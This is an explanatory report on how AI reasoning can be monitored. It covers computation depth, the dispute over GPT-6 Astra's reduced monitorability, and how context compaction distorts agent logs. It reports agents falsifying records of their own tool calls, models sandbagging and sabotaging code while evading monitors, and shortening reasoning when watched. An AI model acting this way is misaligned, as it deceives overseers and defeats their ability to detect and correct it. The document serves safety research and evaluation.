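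- The developer has not modified the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data.

The researchers also explain that, under these conditions, training must not send gradients back through the point. Gradients are the signals used to adjust each part of a network so that later parts do better. If they flowed through the reasoning, training could gradually turn that reasoning into a private code. Ordinary reinforcement learning is acceptable because its gradients start at the chosen token and don't pass through it.

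The rule accounts for training because a channel's format can be misleading. The invented tokens in abstract chain of thought carry fewer bits than ordinary ones, but nobody knows what they mean. English text can be opaque too. Suppose a system repeatedly used a natural language autoencoder to turn its activations into paragraphs and back again. Only English would pass between the steps, but training would have rewarded the text for reconstructing activations, regardless of its apparent meaning. Sheffield and colleagues count both systems as opaque. They concede that a simple limit on the number of bits would need less human judgement, though it would not count abstract chain of thought as opaque.

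They also considered requiring the reasoning to stay legible, but tentatively rejected the idea. A developer could not know its model's depth before training it. The requirement would also give the developer a reason to train the model to write clean English, which might look better but be less honest.

The two definitions differ on whether soft thinking's token mixtures are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat them as readable because the model's training is unchanged and most of each mixture seems to have little effect. Sheffield and colleagues treat them as opaque because a sum of embeddings has no clear equivalent in written language. A thousand steps of soft thinking would therefore leave a model's depth unchanged under Brown-Cohen's definition but multiply it by a thousand under Sheffield's.

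### A worked example

Redwood's gates are more powerful than Google DeepMind's. Each can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may contain up to 10²⁶ of them. For a standard transformer with L layers, a hidden width of d (the number of entries in each token's vector) and a sequence of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. A model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a sequence of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the width adds 320 steps and doubling the sequence length adds 80, but doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

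Sheffield and colleagues work out a more precise bound for Gemma3-1B, a small open model from Google. It has 26 layers, of which 22 can look back over only 512 tokens and four can look back over the full 32,768. The steps in one of the 22 short-range layers are:

| Operation | Steps |
|---|---|
| Compute the keys, the values and the queries that the layer compares with keys (sums over 1,152 numbers) | 10 |
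| Compare queries with keys (sums over 256 numbers) | 9 |
| Rescale the scores and apply an exponential | 2 |
| Average the values from up to 512 tokens | 11 |
| Combine the results (sums over 1,024 numbers) | 10 |
| Normalise and add to the running total | 3 |
| Process each token separately: first sums (over 1,152 numbers) | 10 |
| Rescale and apply the activation function | 2 |
| Process each token separately: second sums (over 6,912 numbers) | 13 |
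| Normalise and add to the running total | 3 |
| Total | 73 |

Some sums take one step fewer than the logarithm suggests because two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit value. A long-range layer averages over 32,768 tokens instead of 512, which takes six more steps, for a total of 79. Choosing the next token takes another 32 steps, mostly to find the highest of 262,144 scores. The bound for the whole model is therefore

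22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

The approximate formula gives a depth of 1,976. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate 4,490 for the same model by hand because each of their gates does less computation, and their automatic calculator gives 5,728. Figures are comparable only if they are calculated under the same rules and with similar effort to tighten them. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

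If Gemma wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its depth would still be 1,954, because every token is a readable point. If it instead took 1,000 latent steps in the style of Coconut, its depth would rise to about 1.9 million, because its layers account for 1,922 of the 1,954 and each latent step would run through them again. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, so a very small model with latent reasoning could be over 100 times as deep as any of them.

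Looping has a milder effect. If Gemma ran all its layers k times for each token, its depth would be about 1,922k + 32, or 7,720 with four loops. A looped model isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary one, since running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once.

The calculation changes if the loops share a KV cache, as in a memory-saving variant that Geiping and colleagues proposed for their looped model. If each token goes through eight loops but the cache has room for only four, the fifth loop overwrites the first loop's entries, and the next token's first loop reads what the previous token's fifth loop computed. Information can now pass from a later loop to an earlier one at every token, so the opaque path grows with the length of the text. An auditor who knew only the number of loops would greatly underestimate the depth.

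### Hard cases

Garbled reasoning text has low depth under Redwood's rule. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports observations by Bronson Schoen, who reads the reasoning of frontier models at the safety organisation Apollo Research. During training, words such as "craft", "vantage" and "marinade" became far more common than in normal English. Schoen estimated that they kept something close to their usual meaning only about a third of the time. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately classed such text as low depth, although that seems wrong. Nobody can predict before training how garbled a model's text will become, and they suspect that garbling will be easier to fix in a model of low depth.

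A text diffusion model that passes only tokens from one revision to the next also has low depth under both definitions. Each draft is text, and the model is trained to imitate text at each revision. But a reader who understands every draft may still not understand the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives 7, the reader learns that the answer changed but not why. DiffusionGemma also passes vectors between revisions, so it has high depth under Redwood's rule, even though Engels and colleagues found those vectors largely readable.

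Mamba and DeltaNet models replace some or all attention with a running state that they update at every token. The depth of their opaque computation is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, even if the serving software processes the tokens one by one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give general recurrent networks a depth that grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but Mamba's depth grows much more slowly because its updates are simpler. Each one multiplies the old state by one quantity and adds another. A circuit can combine such updates in pairs, as it does with a long sum, so a million of them need about 20 rounds. Sheffield and colleagues therefore give Mamba only moderately more depth than a comparable transformer, and DeltaNets slightly more than Mamba because their updates are more complicated to combine.

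Memories that an agent stores as text add no depth, however many it writes. If it stores activations instead, the path can continue from one session into the next, and every cycle of reading, thinking and writing makes it longer. The depth is then limited by the number of writes, not by the model's size or context length. Sheffield and colleagues discuss, but do not adopt, a possible exception for very slow loops, such as one that adds a step each day or week.

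Some experimental models update their own weights while they work on a task, which researchers call test-time training. These updates add depth because they can carry information from the last layer back to the first without putting it into words. Ordinary training between tasks does not count towards depth because it is not part of the system's reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues accept that the simplest kind of test-time training, in which the model only learns to predict the text it is reading, might deserve an exemption. They worry more about designs whose earlier training rewards the model for making useful updates, because this directly teaches it to store information in its weights.

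### Depth in current open models

Depth has grown slowly in open models. Sheffield and colleagues find that it rises with roughly the fourth root of active parameters, the weights a model uses for each token. They combine this with a standard scaling rule, under which active parameters grow with the square root of training compute, so depth grows with the eighth root of compute. If training compute keeps increasing fivefold each year, depth should increase by a factor of 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22 a year and double every three to four years. A design that doubles depth in one step would therefore be a large departure from the trend. This projection could fail if developers find a better balance between depth and width.

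Two recent Chinese models have much more depth per layer than other open models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs two normalisation procedures in each of its 61 layers, and each procedure takes about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. The procedures repeatedly rescale 16 numbers and contain nothing that the model learned, so they could hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition. Using larger gates, which could perform a whole procedure in one step, would remove most of this depth, and so would giving less weight to paths with very little computation.

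The normalisation may not explain the whole difference. Without it, the longest remaining path is only 25% shorter and still has at least 9,150 steps, while the approximate formula gives about 5,400 for a standard model with 61 layers, a width of 8,192 and a million tokens of context.

Kimi-K3 gets its extra depth from a version of DeltaNet, which does contain learned computation. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, but less so than the same depth from stacked layers. These cases show that depth is too crude a measure to rank models that differ by a factor of two or three. Switching to Coconut-style reasoning in the Gemma example increases depth by a factor of about a thousand, a difference that quirks of the definition are unlikely to hide.

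### From depth to monitorability

Depth matters to overseers because of an argument that *Chain of Thought Monitorability* made informally and that both definitions try to make precise. It has four parts:

1. Dangerous plans require long serial reasoning.
2. A shallow model has to write such reasoning down.
3. The writing keeps its ordinary meaning.
4. A reader can therefore catch the plan.

Sheffield and colleagues support the claim about dangerous plans with examples such as secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company. A model can compare many strategies in parallel, but it probably has to develop one of them and revise it when something goes wrong. Complexity theory offers some support, since under widely believed conjectures some general planning problems cannot be solved by any shallow circuit of reasonable size. But these results concern the hardest cases as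 problems grow, and a model might recognise a workable plan from its training data without deriving it.

Some harmful acts also need little planning. The Hugging Face agents falsified records of their own tool calls, which is fairly simple once an agent has thought of it. An agent that can hide one action may then use that hidden action to gain more time to think unobserved. The claim is therefore more convincing for long-running deception than for opportunistic acts. Sheffield and colleagues agree that shallow models can do some harmful things.

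The claim that a shallow model must write down its reasoning has the strongest mathematical basis, since one forward pass provides a limited number of sequential steps. But depth only limits the number of steps, and a model can learn to use those steps better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their base model predicts text more accurately. Some architectural changes also improved this ability. Developers can also train a model to do several previously written steps in one pass without changing its depth. A shallow model might also learn skills from a deeper model's output that it could not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its text.

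No-CoT capability, which is how hard a task a model can do without writing any reasoning, is rising quickly. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK institute's December findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about six minutes for earlier models. OpenAI says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so depth alone seems unlikely to explain the gain.

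Developers therefore need to test no-CoT capability as well as calculate depth. These tests are difficult, according to Sheffield and colleagues, because a model may not try hard when told not to write out its reasoning, and researchers who fine-tune it heavily to bring out its ability may teach it something new.

A model's written reasoning should keep its ordinary meaning because models learned to use words from human text. Researchers can test this by paraphrasing the reasoning as the model works. If the model does just as well, it probably wasn't relying on a code hidden in the original wording. The results so far are mixed. Sheffield and colleagues cite an experiment in which paraphrasing moderately reduced performance, perhaps because it removed expressions of doubt. They also cite an Anthropic test in which training on paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as training on the original.

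Fluent text can also become less informative, even when training penalises only a model's bad outputs and never its reasoning. Some researchers had hoped this restriction would keep the reasoning honest, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows two ways it can fail. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start making its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper's two countermeasures gave a better balance of monitorability and performance than regular training, so the damage is at least partly avoidable. A depth calculation would not show either the problem or the improvement.

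Even if all this holds, a reader may not be able to catch the plan. A shallow model has to write down intermediate results, but not what they are for. An agent that wants to sabotage a program might have to note which parts lack tests and who reviews changes, but an honest engineer would make the same notes. The decision to use this information for sabotage could be simple enough to fit into one forward pass. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

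There is also evidence in favour of monitoring. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests from 2025 in which models had to write out their reasoning to do well, and struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. This is encouraging because the tests gave the models a reason to evade the monitor. But newer models have more control over what they write, so the results may no longer hold.

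Depth is therefore only a limited guide to how easily a model can be monitored. A very large increase in depth removes a technical reason to expect long reasoning to appear in text, so it should prompt much closer testing. It doesn't prove that the model is harder to monitor, as the results for DiffusionGemma showed. At low depth, the technical reason still holds, but the text could be garbled, misleading or too innocent to raise suspicion. Redwood Research wants developers to disclose evidence about their architectures and also asks for direct experiments on monitorability.

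### Measuring computation in groups of agents

Depth can also understate how much unwritten reasoning many agents can do together. Suppose 1,000 copies of a deep latent-reasoning model run side by side and exchange vectors. The group's depth, meaning the longest path through it, is about the same as that of one copy over the same period. But the group can explore many more options and combine the results without writing anything that people can read.

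Sheffield and colleagues propose a companion measure for this case. They define an opaque system as one or more models that interact without readable text, and count the arithmetic operations in the largest such system. With 1,000 copies of a model connected this way, the count is about 1,000 times as high as with one. If the copies exchange ordinary text instead, each counts as a separate system, so the count is the same as for a single copy.

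The companion measure, a count of operations, can't replace depth because it hardly distinguishes an ordinary model from a latent-reasoning one. When an ordinary model produces its last token, it draws on calculations for every earlier token through the KV cache. The count is therefore huge, even though few of the operations happen in sequence. It also rises in direct proportion to the computation each model uses, so ordinary scaling increases it much faster than it increases depth. The measure is most useful for detecting a sudden jump in operations when a developer connects many agents.

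Such a jump could come soon after the first deep latent-reasoning models. Building those models may take a lot of research, but Sheffield and colleagues think connecting them through vectors could then be very easy. If developers can't avoid building such models, the researchers would still want the agents to communicate in text, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

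## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over what made it harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged the same day that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days earlier, the news site The Information had reported that Astra was a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token. Many people concluded that the looping had made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI's researchers blamed the model's greater intelligence instead.

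The cause matters because it determines the remedy. A developer can leave loops out of its next model, drop a training method that distorts the reasoning text, or filter certain documents out of the training data. If greater intelligence is the cause, the developer can remove it only by making the model less intelligent.

Comparing Astra with Sol can't show which change made Astra harder to monitor, because the two models differ in their pretraining, their reinforcement learning and reportedly their architecture.

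### The report and OpenAI's reply

The Information, citing someone with knowledge of Astra's development, called the technique recurrent depth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed TechCrunch's summary, which said the technique lets Astra work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. The article added that the loss of visible thinking wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra. People inside OpenAI were more worried about developers taking the technique much further.

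*Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reported fears that Astra was a dangerous step towards models with opaque reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He thought Astra probably still relied on written reasoning, though less than earlier models did, and worried most about successors with far more loops. Other researchers thought the alarm was excessive because a looped model still writes out its reasoning and a few loops have much the same effect as extra layers.

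OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computation depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report their models' monitorability. Some critics took the reply as very good news. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, had called the report very bad if true, but after the reply he thought the increase in depth was minor.

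The reply rules out the thousandfold increase in depth that Coconut-style reasoning could bring, but it allows a larger change than it seems to, because it compares Astra with GPT-4, a model from 2023, rather than with Sol, the model Astra replaced. If Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, both would be consistent with the reply, and Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

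OpenAI has not officially confirmed the looping either. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka considers looping highly likely but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement. Raschka credits most of Astra's performance to better training methods and data.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarised the tests, and a longer system card described them. OpenAI used three kinds of monitor. A chain-of-thought monitor received the input and the chain of thought, another received the input, tool calls, tool results and final output, and a full-context monitor received everything. For each, OpenAI measured recall, the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches. If recall falls only for the chain-of-thought monitor, the misbehaviour can still be detected from the model's actions.

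When nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything, its reasoning text contained less incriminating information than Sol's, but monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on earlier models. Astra also wrote fewer reasoning tokens, which left monitors with less to read. Most of the decline in monitorability came from tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions. On some other tests, Astra's reasoning remained almost perfectly monitorable or was about as monitorable as Sol's.

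OpenAI then gave Astra reasons to evade its monitors. When the prompt merely mentioned that a monitor would read the reasoning, Astra shortened its reasoning more when it was misbehaving, and it occasionally evaded a monitor that saw only the reasoning. Tomek Korbak, who worked on these tests at OpenAI, said that monitors that saw both reasoning and actions still worked reliably, and that OpenAI had found no successful evasion on tasks that Astra couldn't do without writing out its reasoning.

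The card reports CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning text contains. Developers want a low score, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and none of the frontier models scored above 15.4%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. In September, OpenAI compared reasoning texts of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of its texts, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

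OpenAI had a good reason to compare texts of similar length. A model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer text, so a model that writes less would otherwise score higher even if it had no more control. The comparison is still imperfect, because a problem that takes Astra 1,000 tokens is probably harder than one that takes Sol 1,000 tokens.

These scores also bear on the dispute over looping, which has been reported only in Astra. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol, from 0.017 to 0.19, and about eightfold from Sol to Astra, to 1.56. If Sol has no loops, controllability was already rising at a similar rate without them.

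The most worrying result concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, it could evade even monitors built to detect this. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging on its own initiative. Auditors who test for dangerous abilities depend on the model trying its best. A monitor that sees only actions is of little use, since a wrong answer looks the same whether the model made a mistake or chose to fail. Auditors can still look for inconsistent results, such as failures on easy problems alongside successes on harder ones of the same kind.

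OpenAI also gave Astra ordinary coding work with a secret instruction to sabotage it. Astra evaded monitors more often than Sol, especially when it had a step-by-step guide, but close monitoring of its actions usually caught it. In another test, the secret task was a maths problem that required written working. Astra solved such problems, but the full-context monitor always detected this. OpenAI therefore found no sign of steganography, which here means hiding one line of reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else.

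OpenAI inferred that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The maths test only partly supports this, because the monitor had been told to look for an irrelevant maths problem, and calculations are hard to disguise, whereas a saboteur's notes can look like an honest engineer's.

Astra's alignment scores improved at the same time. It was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised task. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

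The flags are harder to interpret if the monitor that raised them reads reasoning text, as OpenAI's production monitor does. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor catches (its recall). Suppose recall had fallen from 90% to 60%. Half as many flags would then mean that misbehaviour had fallen by only a quarter, since 0.75 × 60/90 = 0.5. Recall would have had to halve to explain the entire drop in flags. That seems unlikely given how well monitors performed when they could see Astra's actions, but the improvement could still be smaller than it looks.

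### OpenAI's explanations

Korbak attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to architectural changes or direct training pressure on the reasoning text. Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) gave a broader account in *An Alien Mind*, writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on CoT monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

The essay also explains why OpenAI had relied on this monitoring. In principle, OpenAI rewards a model for the results of its reasoning but never grades the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. Monitors can then follow whatever ability the model gains by reasoning in text. The method doesn't give the same assurance about what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

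Pachocki gives three causes for the decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Training has to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line between supervised and unsupervised text. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

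The list doesn't include architecture, but not every item on it is about intelligence. Reasoning is mixed with supervised messages because of how OpenAI trains and uses its models, so OpenAI could try to change this. The observation that models are better at manipulating their reasoning describes the rise in controllability but doesn't explain it.

On 10 November, OpenAI published experiments on four possible influences on monitorability: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data written by other models. The researchers used no-CoT capability and controllability as stand-ins for monitorability. Better text prediction (lower perplexity) and some architectural changes raised no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and model-written data could raise controllability. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as developers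 scale them up, although both stand-ins are imperfect.

Astra rose on both measures, so these results suggest it may have become harder to monitor for more than one reason. The study also makes it hard to dismiss architecture as a factor in general. How much Astra's own loops contributed is a separate question, because the effect of an architectural change presumably depends on how far a developer takes it.

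The finding about reinforcement learning reverses the result of the March tests, in which more reinforcement learning was associated with lower controllability. Pachocki's point about mixed text may explain this. Training on maths problems with checkable answers does little to reward a model for controlling how it phrases its reasoning, but long tasks full of messages that graders read might teach it to control its wording generally, and this could carry over into its private reasoning.

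### Perplexity and reasoning without text

For a passage of N tokens, a model's perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss that pretraining minimises, so lowering it is more or less the purpose of pretraining. Researchers measure it on the base model, before any training in how to reason or follow instructions.

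Lower perplexity plausibly brings more no-CoT capability because pretraining directly rewards unwritten reasoning. In pretraining, a model predicts each token in one forward pass, without writing out any reasoning first. If a textbook gives the answer straight after the question, the model can predict it well only by recalling it or working it out within that pass.

Pachocki has also proposed perplexity as a common measure of frontier models' intelligence. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would let people compare developers and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI published its own measurements even though they give competitors a clearer view of its progress. If the link between perplexity and no-CoT capability holds, overseers could also use these figures as an early warning, because a developer knows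 a base model's perplexity before it has trained the finished model.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that the two are strongly correlated and argued that architecture can raise no-CoT capability further. The post asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

The figures from the analysis appear in Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, so they need checking against the original. One part of the analysis covers 25 open-weight models and estimates perplexity on an alignment team's private code, documents and Slack messages, a sensible choice because the models are unlikely to have seen this text in training. The part on Claude models excludes any model that wrote reasoning on more than 10% of problems, and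 marks the remaining models' answers wrong on any problem where they wrote reasoning.

On one benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's capability without chain of thought was about 6.6 standard deviations above a line fitted to earlier models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about 8 standard deviations above the line on another benchmark. Because the figures come from different benchmarks, they don't show that the successor is further off the trend.

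OpenAI's chart shows Astra close to the trend, but OpenAI included Astra when it fitted the line, and an extreme point pulls the line towards itself. Suppose five earlier models are evenly spaced along the perplexity axis and a sixth comes one step further on. Fitting the line to all six would make the sixth model's distance from it about 52% smaller than if the line were fitted to the first five alone. The refit without Astra is therefore a fairer test of whether anything unusual happened. Even so, a figure like 6.6 standard deviations can seem more conclusive than it is. If the line is based on only a few models that happen to lie close to it, even a modest departure will amount to many standard deviations.

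The British government's tests support the same conclusion. In the September system card, UK AISI estimated that Astra could solve, without written reasoning, maths problems that would take a person about 30 minutes. The 40-minute figure mentioned earlier comes from a report by the news site 凤凰网科技 on the trend findings that UK AISI published on 2 December. UK AISI warned in September that Astra might have seen the problems or their solutions in training, which would have inflated the 30-minute estimate. Recalling an answer requires no written reasoning, so the test cannot distinguish recall from the ability it was meant to measure.

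The September estimate also came from a short testing period, in which the institute couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent, so it knew less about whether Astra could use its new abilities to get past monitors in practice. Outsiders have limited means of checking, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off. Testing Astra on new, unpublished problems would be the best way to rule out contamination.

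### Weighing the rival explanations

Greater capability explains some of the decline in Astra's monitorability. No-CoT capability rises as perplexity falls, and the analysis of open-weight models suggests that this isn't limited to OpenAI's models. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, Raschka argues that a stronger model also makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. In the GPT-5.6 family, Luna needed 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable. Raschka saw no evidence that looping had caused the decline.

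But a lower error rate wouldn't explain why Astra shortened its reasoning disproportionately when it was misbehaving and knew about a monitor. A steady gain in capability also wouldn't put Astra so far above the earlier trend. Either the trend bends upwards at low perplexity, or something else changed too.

Looping is a plausible explanation for the excess in no-CoT capability, since it lets a model do more computation before each token. It explains the rise in controllability less well, because controllability was already rising quickly before looping was reported. It also doesn't easily explain why monitorability fell mostly in particular tests, since extra computation should reduce the need for written reasoning in every kind of task. Looping could still affect controllability indirectly, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning is free to write whatever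 the instruction requires.

Training pressure fits the uneven pattern better. In many of the tests where monitorability fell, an honest account of the reasoning could count against the model. Controllability also increased during Astra's training. If the architecture stayed the same throughout, training must have produced that increase, although looping might have sped it up.

OpenAI denies that it put direct pressure on Astra's reasoning text, but developers have done this by accident before. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI unintentionally graded the reasoning of several earlier models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research found this evidence largely reassuring in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, estimating that it removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying those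 models. Until Astra caught up, Claude models scored much higher on controllability than OpenAI's, possibly because Anthropic had accidentally trained on their reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* showed that pressure can also be indirect.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports experiments on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through different kinds of training: pressure to write briefly, training against a monitor, and training on artificial documents. Rewarding each model for reasoning that was informative about its own output improved monitorability in all three. Training alone can therefore both reduce monitorability and restore it, so restoring Astra's monitorability through training wouldn't prove that training had caused the decline.

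Pretraining data has received the least attention in this dispute. The internet now contains a lot of writing about how AI companies read their models' reasoning, and a model trained on this writing may know what monitors look for and expect to be monitored. The data was also among the things that changed in Astra, since OpenAI says it altered the composition of the pretraining data to improve alignment. The experiment with artificial documents shows that training text alone can make a model less monitorable, and OpenAI's November study found that model-written data can increase controllability. Neither result shows how large the effect was in Astra.

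Astra's two increases seem to have different causes. Better pretraining probably accounts for much of the rise in no-CoT capability, and looping or contamination likely explains the rest. The rise in controllability seems more likely to have come from reinforcement learning and data. OpenAI's claim that architecture played no important part is plausible for controllability but poorly supported for no-CoT capability.

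### An experiment that would separate them

"Better pretraining" and "looping" may overlap as explanations, because looping can improve a model's predictions, which lowers its perplexity and thereby raises its no-CoT capability. For example, adding loops might raise a model's no-CoT capability from 6 to 18 minutes, with lower perplexity accounting for the increase from 6 to 12. An analyst who compared models of equal perplexity would then credit looping with only the remaining factor of 1.5, although removing the loops would eliminate the whole threefold gain. Someone deciding whether to adopt looping needs to know the total effect. Predicting no-CoT capability from perplexity requires knowing what looping adds beyond its effect on perplexity.

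OpenAI could estimate both by training families of smaller models that differ in one respect at a time:

| Models to compare | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Looped and ordinary models with the same data and training compute | The total effect of looping |
| Looped and ordinary models with the same perplexity | What looping adds beyond better prediction |
| Copies of one base model, trained further with Sol's or Astra's reinforcement learning | The effect of the newer reinforcement learning |
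| Models pretrained with and without documents about CoT monitoring | The effect of knowing about monitors |
| Smaller and larger models built to the same recipe | The effect of scale |

The causes might also strengthen one another. For example, reinforcement learning might teach a looped model to leave out reasoning that an ordinary model would still need to write. Testing every combination of two architectures, two kinds of reinforcement learning and two datasets would take eight models at each size. Repeating this at three or four sizes would show whether the effects grow with scale.

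Each model would need tests of no-CoT capability on new problems and of controllability at a fixed length on the same tasks. For monitorability itself, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets from OpenAI's test suite and code for a score called g-mean². The score multiplies the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of good behaviour that it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero. Running all three kinds of monitor would show whether any lost evidence was still available in the models' actions.

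OpenAI could run a quicker experiment on Astra itself by reducing the number of loops and checking whether no-CoT capability falls more than general performance. But a model trained with a fixed number of loops may work badly with fewer, which would make the result hard to interpret. OpenAI could also test saved versions of Astra from before and after reinforcement learning to see how much each measure rose during that stage.

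Outside researchers could try the looping comparison with a small open model. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which Raschka describes, runs its 22 layers twice, so a natural comparison would be a model with 44 separate layers. The results might not apply to a model like Astra. In one study that Raschka discusses, an ordinary transformer beat looped designs at the smallest size, but a design that varied the number of loops for each token caught up at larger sizes and often did better. Only a developer with far more computing power can test whether looping's effect on monitorability also changes with size.

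## Memory that is compressed or stored as numbers

Anyone investigating an AI system's behaviour needs to know which instructions, tool results and earlier conclusions of its own the system had in view when it acted. In a short conversation, the transcript shows this. But an agent that works for hours can produce more text than fits in its model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Developers therefore shorten the text, remove parts of the KV cache or store memories in another form, so the transcript may no longer match what the model had in view.

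In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox and told it not to act until they said so. When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced the conversation with a summary, and the agent then received a scripted message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait, so the agent no longer had it. An investigator with only the full transcript would see a clear instruction and probably conclude that the agent had ignored it.

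### Why logs keep text

A model's KV cache is the most direct record of what is in its context, but it takes up a lot of space. The 80-layer model from the earlier example stores 8 pairs of keys and values per token in each layer, one for each of its key-value heads. This comes to about 330 KB per token, so a session of 100,000 tokens needs about 33 GB of cache, compared with about 400 KB of text. Because the cache is roughly 80,000 times as large, operators keep the text instead.

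This is usually a sensible choice, because anyone with the weights and the exact tokens can recompute the cache, apart from small numerical differences. But they need to know which tokens were available to the model at the moment in question. A log of everything that entered the session is not enough if it doesn't show what the software later removed.

### Replacing the conversation with a summary

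Compaction replaces a long context with a shorter version so that an agent can keep working. Usually, the harness counts tokens and, near the limit, prompts the model to summarise its work so far. The harness then starts a new context with the developer's standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) reports that many harnesses do this when the context window is 90–95% full.

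Anthropic will also do this on its own servers. Claude writes a summary that replaces the older turns, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. The customer's software can request the summary and swap it in, or the service can do both automatically at a set number of tokens. Customers can keep recent turns word for word. They can also write their own summarisation prompt, which Anthropic suggests when the default summary drops something needed in a later turn.

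Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a related feature that removes material without summarising it. The server can clear old tool results and old reasoning before the prompt reaches Claude. The customer's own copy of the conversation may still contain this material, so a log made from that copy would include text that the model did not receive. Developers can use such features to improve performance as well as to save money. Salle and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that clearing tool results alone improved performance on an internal search test by 29%.

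### What the summaries leave out

Salle and colleagues tested compaction on long tasks such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs. They varied when compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the OpenAI models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every setting. But an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.38 on the research benchmark at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

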